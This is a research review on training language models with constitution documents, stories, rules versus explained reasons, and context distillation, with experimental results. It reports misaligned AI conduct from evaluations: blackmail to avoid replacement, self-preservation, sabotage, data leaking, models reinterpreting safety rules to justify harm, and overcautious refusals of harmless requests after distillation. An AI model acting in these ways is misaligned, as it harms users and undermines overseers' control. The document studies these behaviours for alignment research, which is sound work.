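If a news story in the training documents describes a company's plan to replace Claude, and the next sentence begins "Claude replied that", the model needs some representation of what Claude tends to do in order to predict the rest. When the model later learns to write as Claude in conversations, it can use the same representation. But a model could also represent Claude in detail and still not use that representation when writing its own answers.

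Kutasov and colleagues expected documents to help in two ways. If the documents gave the model a detailed picture of Claude's character, later fine-tuning on a few of Claude's traits might bring out the rest. The documents might also change what the model expects of AI systems in general, which would matter if the model relies on those expectations in situations its safety training didn't cover.

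They arrived at this fallback hypothesis by asking why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail. They now mostly blame a gap in its safety data, which hardly covered the use of tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model therefore had little to guide it except the writing about AIs in its training data, including a lot of science fiction. They also considered two other explanations, that safety training might have accidentally encouraged such conduct and that training for other purposes might have had bad side effects. In their later experiments, further RL improved the behaviour even of a model that had not been trained on any special documents, which they take as evidence against both. That RL targeted harmlessness, though, so the result is only weak evidence about what training for coding or mathematics might do.

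In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Some of the effect of its safety training evidently depended on the name. The researchers separately tested whether fiction shapes what a model does under other names. They had a pretrained model write clearly fictional stories about AIs that act in accordance with the constitution, then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by generic chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less often in blackmail and other honeypot scenarios than a model trained only on the transcripts, although the stories did not target those scenarios.

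*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests the same idea from the beginning of training. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. Removing most of that text reduced misalignment, and so did adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI. Later safety training narrowed the differences between the models, but after further fine-tuning on harmless data, they drifted back towards their earlier rates of misalignment. The fallback hypothesis predicts this result, though these models were far smaller than Claude.

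### How documents change what examples teach

If a model falls back on what it has read, documents should matter most when the fine-tuning examples are ambiguous. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with a toy case in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned a model on chats in which an assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could reflect a general preference for affordable things or for American things.

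The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining a set of cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly.

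Probability theory offers a way to see why the two stages might need each other. Treat each possible character of the assistant as a hypothesis $V$ and the cheese chats as data $D$. Then

$$P(V \mid D) \propto P(D \mid V)\,P(V)$$

where $P(V)$ is how plausible the character was before fine-tuning. In the table below, the model has read the affordability documents, and the cheese chats are 50 times as likely from an assistant with either value as from a neutral one. All the numbers are invented.

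| Character of the assistant | After the documents | Relative likelihood of the chats | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Values affordability | 0.09 | 50 | 0.76 |
| Values American things | 0.01 | 50 | 0.08 |

The documents alone leave the probability of affordability at 0.09. The chats alone, starting from 0.05 for each value, would raise both to about 0.42. Together they make affordability by far the most probable, because the chats make a neutral assistant unlikely and the documents favour affordability over the other value. Training a network does not carry out this calculation, so experiments are needed to test whether it has a similar effect.

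Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models. For each value they computed

$$\left[T(\text{docs, cheese}) - T(\text{no docs, cheese})\right] - \left[T(\text{docs, no cheese}) - T(\text{no docs, no cheese})\right]$$

where $T$ is how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means that the documents add more when the cheese chats follow than when they do not. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model gave +0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, the latter within the margin of error. Much of the effect came from reading alone. In three of the six models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them. Each result rests on a single training run, but it seems that documents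 shift a model's values fairly reliably and steer the lesson of later examples only some of the time.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and the protection of goals. In it, they explain how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. They also draw on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, on 41 million tokens of documents about this specification, and then used SFT on single-turn conversations in line with it. The harmful options in their version of the test included leaking data and endangering an employee.

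The comparison models went through SFT without being trained on the documents. In the stronger baseline, the example answers included the reasoning behind them. Baines and colleagues later re-tested the published models, and the table gives both the original and the re-tested misalignment rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-tested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-tested |
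|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| SFT with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The result for Qwen2.5 held up when Baines and colleagues retrained the model themselves. They got 6% with the documents and 44% without. The advantage on Qwen3 is small, and in the re-test it is only three percentage points.

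Training on the documents alone did not come close to the results of combining them with SFT conversations either, but it greatly reduced the number of conversations needed. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar rate of misbehavior if it had first been trained on the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the answers contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. With the largest set of conversations with reasoning, however, Qwen3's rate was close to zero with or without the documents. The test cannot distinguish between models that hardly ever misbehave, so it is unclear whether the documents taught Qwen3 something the conversations could not, or only reduced the number of conversations it needed.

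In both models, training on documents and then on answers without reasoning also worked better than SFT on answers with reasoning. This could matter to developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, since training the reasoning directly may make it a less reliable record. As with the advice data, the researchers knew which failing they wanted to prevent and wrote the specification to address it.

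### What reading does without matching examples

In the Qwen experiments, the SFT conversations demonstrated the same specification that the documents discussed. Kutasov and colleagues instead followed document training with fine-tuning on a small, generic set of chat transcripts. This got the model used to conversation without teaching any particular behaviour, so any difference between models must come from the documents. Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

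This is strong evidence that text can change conduct without any scoring of the model's answers at that stage, although the generic transcripts came from one of Anthropic's RL runs, so scoring was involved earlier. The method also needs a lot of text. One collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The advice conversations brought misalignment down to about 1% with only 3 million tokens. The starting models and tests differ, so these figures can't be compared exactly, but a model probably learns far more per token from worked answers than from descriptions.

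Training on more documents does not always help. In the ship-assignment experiments of Baines and colleagues, where the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, Gemma 3 27B followed the charter 48% of the time after 5 million tokens of charter documents and 75% after 190 million. The larger GLM-4.5-Air stayed at about 90% when training was extended to a billion tokens. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, showed no effect at any amount they tried.

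Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, to add to the constitution documents. In the stories, an AI shows what they call good mental health. It sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts and feelings. A story can present the reasons for an action from the character's point of view, which a chat transcript can rarely do. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, even though many of them are about undramatic situations, such as an awkward conversation with a user. The researchers do not know whether the psychological content matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

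The researchers also tested whether the document format matters. They had Claude turn every document in each collection into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, whereas chat data mainly teaches it how to use them. Training on chats full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the claims are true, but it might also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

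The documents that worked best were imitations of ordinary web text and loose discussions of the constitution, like a student's report on a national constitution. They did better than documents stating that Claude follows the constitution, or that AIs which follow it in one respect also follow it in others. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But larger collections of documents both improved recall and reduced blackmail, so the correlation may partly reflect the amount of training text. Anthropic also reports that its study *Believe It or Not*, which used documents to plant facts in models, found that this training creates genuine beliefs in some cases but not in others.

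### What else a model picks up

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found it harder to reproduce these gains on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team used four tests that differed from its training conversations. One was the agentic misalignment test. In another, Gemini played a therapist while a second model played a client with growing delusions who tried to get Gemini to confirm them. SFT on synthetic conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from SFT.

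The final models were about as capable as before, but many weeks of earlier attempts at document training had failed, often severely damaging Gemini's abilities. The team suspects that one mistake was training on documents after Gemini had already learned to be an assistant, because the documents could then overwrite basic chat skills. Training a pretrained model on the documents first and doing the chat training afterwards seemed to work better.

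Training on the synthetic conversations, which contained no tool calls, also sometimes made models worse at using tools. The team found that mixing in ordinary chat data reduced the damage. A model that has lost the ability to use a tool may give a made-up reason for not using it, which can look like a principled refusal in a safety test. Experimenters who see fewer harmful actions after document training or SFT therefore need to check that the model could still have carried them out. Baines and colleagues report milder side effects in GLM-4.5-Air. Its general knowledge hardly changed, but it followed formatting instructions slightly less well and refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

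A model may also learn an unwanted habit that no single example teaches. The DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but nearly every vague request in the data led to a question, and the trained model started asking for clarification even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. The team explains that a dataset full of cases where situation X calls for behaviour Y, with too few where Y is wrong, teaches the model to do Y all the time. For the same reason, the team came to prefer a fuller description of the traits, one that also explains how to weigh them against each other and when not to act on them.

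Documents can have the same problem. In an early collection, many stories had a character who criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right all along. The team thought this sent a muddled signal and told the writing model to avoid it. To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model read batches of the data and list recurring patterns, merged the lists, and counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample.

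In one trial, the team removed training conversations in which the assistant opens by validating the user's feelings, a habit they had suspected of leading the model to confirm clients' delusions. The trained model opened that way 20% of the time instead of 26%, but it was no less likely to confirm a client's delusions. A model can evidently copy superficial features of its training text without its score on a safety test changing. The team considers this one advantage of documents, which can teach a model what good behaviour is like without also teaching it a particular way of formatting answers.

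### Rules that the documents describe and the examples omit

Document training is attractive mainly because it might cover situations for which a developer has no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with the ship charter, which contains seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents covered all seven rules, but only five ever decided the choice in the fine-tuning examples, which always followed the charter. The other two were a weekly limit, which disqualifies a crew that has already completed three runs, and a tie-break in favour of the crew with more deferrals in the current quarter.

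After fine-tuning, the models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had read unrelated text instead. Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its copy. Reading about a rule therefore made the models more likely to follow it, but even GLM-4.5-Air went against the charter in almost half of the cases.

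Some of this gain came from worked cases in the documents, which are close to being examples themselves. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of pure description, the gain shrank in both models. They report that it was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean that the gain fell to that fraction of its former size or fell by that fraction. GLM would still have followed the missing rules about 44% of the time under the first reading and about 28% under the second. For Gemma, the figures are about 30% and 33%.

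A related experiment on Gemma 3 12B is easier to interpret. The researchers removed the worked cases for every rule and fine-tuned the model on examples that fitted both the charter and the profit motive. Without any charter documents, the model followed the charter 22% of the time when the two motives conflicted. The usual documents raised this to 65%, and documents with only descriptions raised it to 37%. Removing worked cases from the profit documents made almost no difference, perhaps because "choose the cheapest crew" is easy to apply without examples, while a ranked series of tests and tie-breaks takes practice.

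In a second setting, the models trained on documents about Python 4, an invented version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples used four of its new rules and left out four others, such as writing AND in capitals. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the omitted rules in 75% of the problems designed to call for them. After about a thousand examples, its rate fell to 50%, and the rate for the smaller Gemma 4 12B fell from 48% to 9%. The examples didn't contradict the omitted rules, but none of their code used them, and a model that imitates such code probably learns to write without them.

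These results look discouraging compared with the drop in blackmail from 65% to 19%, which also involved situations that the training text did not cover. One possible reason is that the charter's missing rules are arbitrary. A model can't infer the deferral tie-break from the spirit of the other rules, so it has to remember that rule and apply it at the right moment. But a model that understands Claude's character well can infer that Claude would not blackmail an engineer, even if it has never read about such a case. If this is right, documents can extend a general character to new situations, but a developer who needs a model to follow a specific, arbitrary rule should also demonstrate it.

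This explanation leaves some doubt, because OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also finds that documents have less influence as tests move further from the training text, even though it studies good and bad conduct in general rather than arbitrary rules. Both lines of work found that examples help. The ship charter had more influence when documents worked through cases, and the constitution had more influence when Kutasov and colleagues added stories that show an AI acting well and explain why.

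## Rules, reasons and descriptions of character

The ship charter is a list of arbitrary rules, whereas much of Anthropic's constitution explains what Claude should care about and why. Before training a model on a text, a developer must decide which kind to write, and the two best-known documents differ in emphasis.

### The case for rules and the case for judgment

OpenAI leans towards explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) begins with general aims such as helping users and preventing harm, but OpenAI calls these "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict. If a user wants help hurting somebody, the aim of helping favours assisting, while the aim of preventing harm favours refusing. OpenAI therefore gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the root rules, but a user can override the guideline against swearing just by asking the model to talk like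 a realistic pirate. A model could in theory derive many of the lesser rules from the higher ones, but OpenAI thinks that doing so during a conversation is impractical and would make the model less predictable.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds reasons for written rules that concern people more than models. Published rules let users tell a bug from intended behaviour and give testers a standard to measure against. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the decisions about which requests to refuse, and the public could not debate them. Smarter models do not remove this problem, since "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. But OpenAI also expects trust to depend increasingly on skills and dispositions that rules cannot fully capture, such as communicating uncertainty well.

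Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and leave less room for manipulation. They keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving serious help to a bioweapons attack, because an error there would do so much harm. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, and they try to explain the rules they do include, partly because they expect this approach to generalize better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints".

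Joe Carlsmith, speaking for himself at Yale Law School in March 2026, argued that turning moral common sense into a system often loses much of it. Models already understand it well, he said, so forcing a model to follow a crude system can make it behave worse. He also conceded that people often can't tell from the constitution what Claude will do, and that companies are making such choices on "scanty, underdeveloped, often non-public evidence".

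This disagreement is partly about the reader, since OpenAI writes mainly for people and Anthropic writes mainly for Claude. A long list of rules could be best for public scrutiny even if explained values were best for training. Researchers can test which text carries over better to new situations, which is what matters for a model's dispositions.

### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment on how little text a model needs. They had a language model choose the better of two answers according to a written principle, then trained a preference model on its choices. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. The other set had nine versions of a single idea, that an AI should do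 what is best for humanity. One comparison used the same questions and answers for both sets, so any difference between the preference models had to come from the principles.

The general idea worked almost as well as the specific principles on some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. On these, the preference model chose the harmless option nearly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general idea was effective only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse.

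Kundu and colleagues used preference models as scorers in RL. An assistant trained with a general principle, along with human judgments of helpfulness, was nearly as harmless as one trained with principles about specific harms. When they left out the helpfulness judgments, the assistant eventually became evasive. The experiment shows that a large enough model can learn a lot from a vague instruction. But because the principles reached these assistants only through scores, it cannot show whether written principles shape a model's dispositions without penalties.

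A vague instruction also leaves more for the model to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, following Kundu and colleagues, that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. The model may therefore favour perspectives that are common in that data, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles still give finer control over particular harms.

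### Adding reasons or adding more rules

The 2023 experiment varied how general the principles were, but it did not test whether explaining a rule helps. Li and colleagues tested this in their work on document training. They set out two hypotheses. One is that a model that knows why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The other is that values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, in which case a longer list of rules would do better because it covers more of those situations.

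The researchers wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contains only the rules and the behaviour they require. The second also explains the values and motivations behind each rule. The third instead divides each rule into many subrules and is about as long as the second, which helps separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of extra length. They then trained Qwen models on documents about each specification, followed by example answers with reasoning, using equal amounts of data for all three.

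Both additions lowered the average misalignment rate on the agentic misalignment test. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Training on the rules alone had introduced this behavior.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| The same rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
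| The same rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

On Qwen2.5, adding reasons removed nearly all of the policy misuse, while adding subrules removed less than half. On Qwen3, policy misuse was too rare to distinguish the two effects clearly.

A subrule may help less because it gives the model more wording to argue about. Suppose a rule forbids leaking confidential files, and a model persuades itself that sending them to a journalist is whistleblowing rather than leaking. A subrule about journalists would rule out that argument, but the model could make the same one about a regulator or a rival firm. If the model has learned that the rule protects people who trusted the company with their information, the argument is harder to make for any recipient. This example fits the results, but the results also give some support to the case for rules, since a developer who distrusts broad values could still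 get part of the benefit by writing more detailed rules.

Li and colleagues measured these effects after document training and SFT, without adding an RL stage of their own. Their comparison is therefore direct evidence that the content of a text matters even when nobody scores the model's answers.

### A comparison in which reasons made little difference

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, got a different result with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They also wrote several constitutions around the same five rules. Three of the rules are to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two are to favour America and to prefer six cheeses common there over six European ones. These two served mainly to show how well the model had learned its constitution.

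The "bare" constitution gives no reason for the rules. Under the "assigned" one, the rules bind the model only because the constitution assigns them. The "value-grounded" one derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. Its reason for honesty, for instance, is that an American engineer who relies on a false report loses a week to foreign competitors.

The assigned version resembles what Carlsmith calls a constitution as law, where a model values only doing what the document requires. Anthropic aims instead for a constitution as character, where a model values honesty for its own sake rather than because a document demands it. Carlsmith worries that a purely law-like model would resemble a person who would obey any document, including a monstrous one.

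Khursheed and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each constitution, first with documents and example answers, then with RL scored by a constitution judge. The models learned the different motivations. When the researchers asked the models about their preferences, the assigned model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. Yet the three differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability. They also remained about equally harmful after further RL that rewarded breaking the rule against harm, and the value-grounded model argued its way around that rule about as often as the others.

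One result weakly suggested that reasons helped. Before that further RL, the value-grounded model took harmful actions in the agentic misalignment test about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, while the bare and assigned models did so somewhat more often. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so the difference could be due to chance.

The quality of the reasons may explain much of the conflict with Li and colleagues. The value-grounded constitution treats honesty and avoiding harm as means to a national goal. It justifies the rule against harm largely by the need for the world to trust American AI, which gives a model little reason to refuse a private request about using stolen credit cards. Later RL also often weakened the underlying pro-America preference, even when the reward did not oppose the constitution, while the preference for certain cheeses mostly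 survived. When that pro-America preference weakens, the model has less reason to follow rules that depend on it.

The RL with a constitution judge could also have hidden a difference. All three constitutions require nearly the same conduct, so the judge would have rewarded nearly the same answers whatever the motivation behind them. This could have shrunk any advantage that one text had given its model. The models of Li and colleagues never went through this stage.

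gpt-oss-20b also had less room to improve. Before this training, it already refused every harmful request in one standard set when they were plainly worded, and it partly followed the rules on honesty and on gaming evaluations. The Qwen models, by contrast, had started out taking the harmful action in more than half of their agentic misalignment runs.

The constitutions also don't separate reasons from detail as cleanly as the three specifications of Li and colleagues do. Even the bare version includes an instruction to judge an answer by its effects in the world, however a user words the request. The assigned version adds subrules under each rule, and extra detail of this kind had reduced misalignment in the Qwen models. A clearer test would give each rule its own reason, such as that people get hurt, and measure the models before and after RL.

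The evidence so far suggests that reasons can help, but not that any reason will work. The choice of model could also matter, since the positive result comes from two Qwen models and the negative one from a single model of a different family.

### Describing who the model is

A text can also describe a character without giving rules or reasons. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on attitudes to risk in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They were interested in a proposal to make misaligned AI less dangerous by making it risk-averse. An AI that dislikes gambling with resources might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of taking a small chance of seizing far more.

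The researchers wanted a definite degree of caution, which they expressed with the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is wealth in dollars. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before. For a coin flip between \$100 and nothing, the average of $e^{-0.01x}$ is $0.5e^{-1} + 0.5 \approx 0.684$. The sure payment with the same value is $-100 \ln 0.684$, or about \$38. An agent with this utility function prefers a sure \$39 to the coin flip, but prefers the coin flip to a sure \$37. It is not timid, and would turn down a sure \$5 for a 75% chance of \$600.

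Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 constitutions with this target. Half use declarative statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The other half use procedures that start from a trigger, such as a decision about resources, and describe what the model does next. The constitutions also vary in whether they include worked gambles and sample values of the function. The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave with no prompt as they would when prompted with a constitution. The training situations were open-ended, while the main test offered menus of gambles with explicit probabilities.

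Declarative statements worked better than procedures on all four models, by an especially large margin on the biggest Gemma model. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a statement like "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a whole character, while a procedure applies to only one kind of situation. Adding worked gambles usually did not help and often made the results worse. Baines and colleagues had found the opposite for worked cases in the ship documents, but their models trained directly on the cases, whereas the gambles appeared only in the constitution that guided training.

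The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. The Gemma models hardly changed until they trained on more than about two million tokens, after which they improved sharply. An experimenter who stopped at one million could have concluded that the constitution had no effect. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. All four models, however, readily followed the constitutions when given them in the prompt.

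The researchers also changed the format of the test, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. In these versions, the best Qwen models chose the option that fits the target 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on benchmark-style questions. On Gemma, training on benchmark-style questions worked as well or better.

A description of character may convey a trait but not how strong it should be. The larger Gemma model was too cautious every time on gambles where the target agent would be nearly indifferent. The trait also affected related preferences, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones, which the researchers had not intended.

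## Distilling a model that has the principles in its prompt

In the risk experiment, models readily followed constitutions in their prompts. Context distillation uses this ability for training. A developer puts the principles in the prompt of one copy of a model, the teacher. A second copy, the student, gets only the user's question and learns to answer as the teacher would. In the basic version, both copies start with the same parameters, so the teacher's only advantage is the text in its prompt. That text can also be feedback on a particular answer, but here it is a general set of principles.

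### From prompting to training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of them wrote 14 sample conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model trained only to predict text behaved like that assistant when its prompt included these conversations. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

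Context distillation trains a model to predict text from a large corpus as it would with the 14 conversations in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have had a different effect. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists occur, but it does not predict 64 at the start of a new text. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including one for toxic language, though people who chatted with them seemed to notice a slight decline.

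*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions, explanations and worked reasoning. In one experiment, the teacher had a full description of a task and the student had only the input. Training raised the student's average score over ten tasks from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher averaged 43.4, so training recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions.

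The researchers also tested whether a second round of distillation could overwrite the first, which matters to a developer who revises a constitution. They trained the student to perform a different task for each of four numbers, then reassigned the numbers. When each task had its own kind of input, the retrained student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was relying mostly on the input rather than the number. Mixing the inputs lowered the score with a wrong number to 16%. A distilled instruction can therefore become attached to the wrong cue, and a student that has only seen principles applied to obviously dangerous questions might apply them only to such questions.

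### Two ways to match a teacher

To train the student, a developer needs a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options $a$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Suppose a prompted teacher, given a risky question, refuses with probability 0.60, gives a careful explanation with probability 0.39 and gives harmful instructions with probability 0.01. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possible students with this teacher.

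| | Refusal | Careful explanation | Harmful instructions | Forward KL (teacher first) | Reverse KL (student first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student X | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Student Y | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Forward KL averages over the teacher's answers. It favours X, which explains as often as the teacher does, and X's harmful answers add little to X's total because the teacher hardly ever gives one. Reverse KL averages over the student's answers, so the same harmful answers add 0.15 × log 15, or about 0.41, to X's total. Reverse KL therefore favours Y, even though Y has almost stopped explaining. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero on both, so the choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher or hasn't yet.

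The developer must also decide who writes the text on which to compare the two models. Let $c$ be the principles, $\pi_0$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes:

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

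If the trainer keeps only the tokens the teacher wrote, and not its probabilities for other tokens, distillation becomes ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. Kutasov and colleagues therefore did a filtered form of off-policy distillation when they added an ethics passage to Claude's system prompt and removed it before training.

In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher, with the principles in its prompt, computes its own probabilities at every token of the student's answer:

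$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The off-policy loss here uses forward KL and the on-policy loss uses reverse KL. These pairings are common, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the source of the text and the measure of disagreement as separate choices.

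On-policy training lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which the teacher's text may never contain. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a prompt for safety classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech, into Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 70.7% without the prompt, 75.3% with it, 77.2% after off-policy distillation and 79.6% after on-policy distillation. In another run, on-policy training also damaged an unrelated medical skill less than off-policy training did. On-policy training worked better with a frozen teacher than with one that changed along with the student.

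### Whether distillation penalises answers

Like SFT, off-policy distillation uses no penalties, because the student only imitates the teacher's text. Dilkes and colleagues note that the two early methods also used no task reward.

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. A common version, as Song and Zheng describe it, looks only at the token $y_t$ that the student wrote and computes

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

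This number replaces the advantage in the RL update. If the student opens with "Sure" with probability 0.5 and the prompted teacher would with probability 0.05, $r_t$ is about −2.3 and training makes "Sure" less likely. Comparing the two models' whole distributions at each position reduces the noise without changing the average update at that position.

When the student rarely gives the good answer, on-policy distillation acts much like an ordinary penalty. Suppose B is a good answer and A and C are bad ones. The student gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40, and the prompted teacher gives them with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. An average off-policy step of size 1 on the logits raises B from 0.02 to 0.07, and B gains most of what A loses. An on-policy step with reverse KL raises B only to 0.024, and most of the probability taken from A goes to C, which rises to 0.45.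 The teacher's strong preference for B has little effect on the on-policy step because the student hardly ever produces B.

So on-policy distillation does not meet the strictest meaning of "without penalties", because the student's own tokens receive a score determined by the principles, and a low score makes those tokens less likely. This scoring does not require a judge to grade the whole answer or the teacher to evaluate whether each token is good.

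### Safe answers that stopped being helpful

*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with reward training on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that accepts images and text. The 9,000 training examples mixed safety questions with general ones. The distillation teacher was the same model with a safety constitution in its prompt. The reward training used GRPO, with a reward model scoring answers for both helpfulness and safety. One test, BeaverTails-V, compares a trained model's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50 means no change.

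Distillation scored 64.5 for safety, about the same as GRPO's 63.8, but its helpfulness fell to 25.0, while GRPO's stayed at 50.7. A second test of the same type showed a similar loss of helpfulness. However, on VLGuard, a benchmark that also measures compliance with safe requests, the GRPO model's compliance fell from 95% to 52%, while the distilled model's was 97%.

The distilled model therefore still answered many safe questions, but its answers now had little substance. When asked about how circus elephants are trained, the original model described the techniques, explained which were abusive and used evidence from the picture. The distilled model began "I can't help with that" and offered to suggest sanctuaries instead.

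Distillation sometimes fails in mathematics because the student learns shortcuts from a solution that only the teacher can see. Wen and colleagues found little sign of copying here, since the students' answers shared few words with the text in the teacher's prompt. They traced the problem to the teacher, which gave shorter, less varied answers and refused more often when the constitution was in its prompt. Reverse KL then pushed the student further in that direction, much as it favours student Y in the table above. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain restored helpfulness to 45.9 but reduced the safety score to 50.8, no better than the original model's.

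Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They treat an answer as a point with two coordinates, one for how expressive it is and one for how far it violates the constitution. If the two directions were independent, training could reduce the violation and leave expressiveness alone. If they overlap by an amount $\rho$, the movement in expressiveness is approximately

$$v^H \approx \frac{\rho\,\beta\,\eta}{1-\rho^2}\,\max(0,\; y^S - y^S_{\text{limit}})$$

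where $y^S - y^S_{\text{limit}}$ is how far the answer is over the safety limit, and $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the push. With $\rho = -0.5$, each unit of movement towards safety costs half a unit of expressiveness. This describes how the collapse could happen, but the result depends on $\rho$ being negative and on the safety push outweighing everything else.

### Training the teacher first

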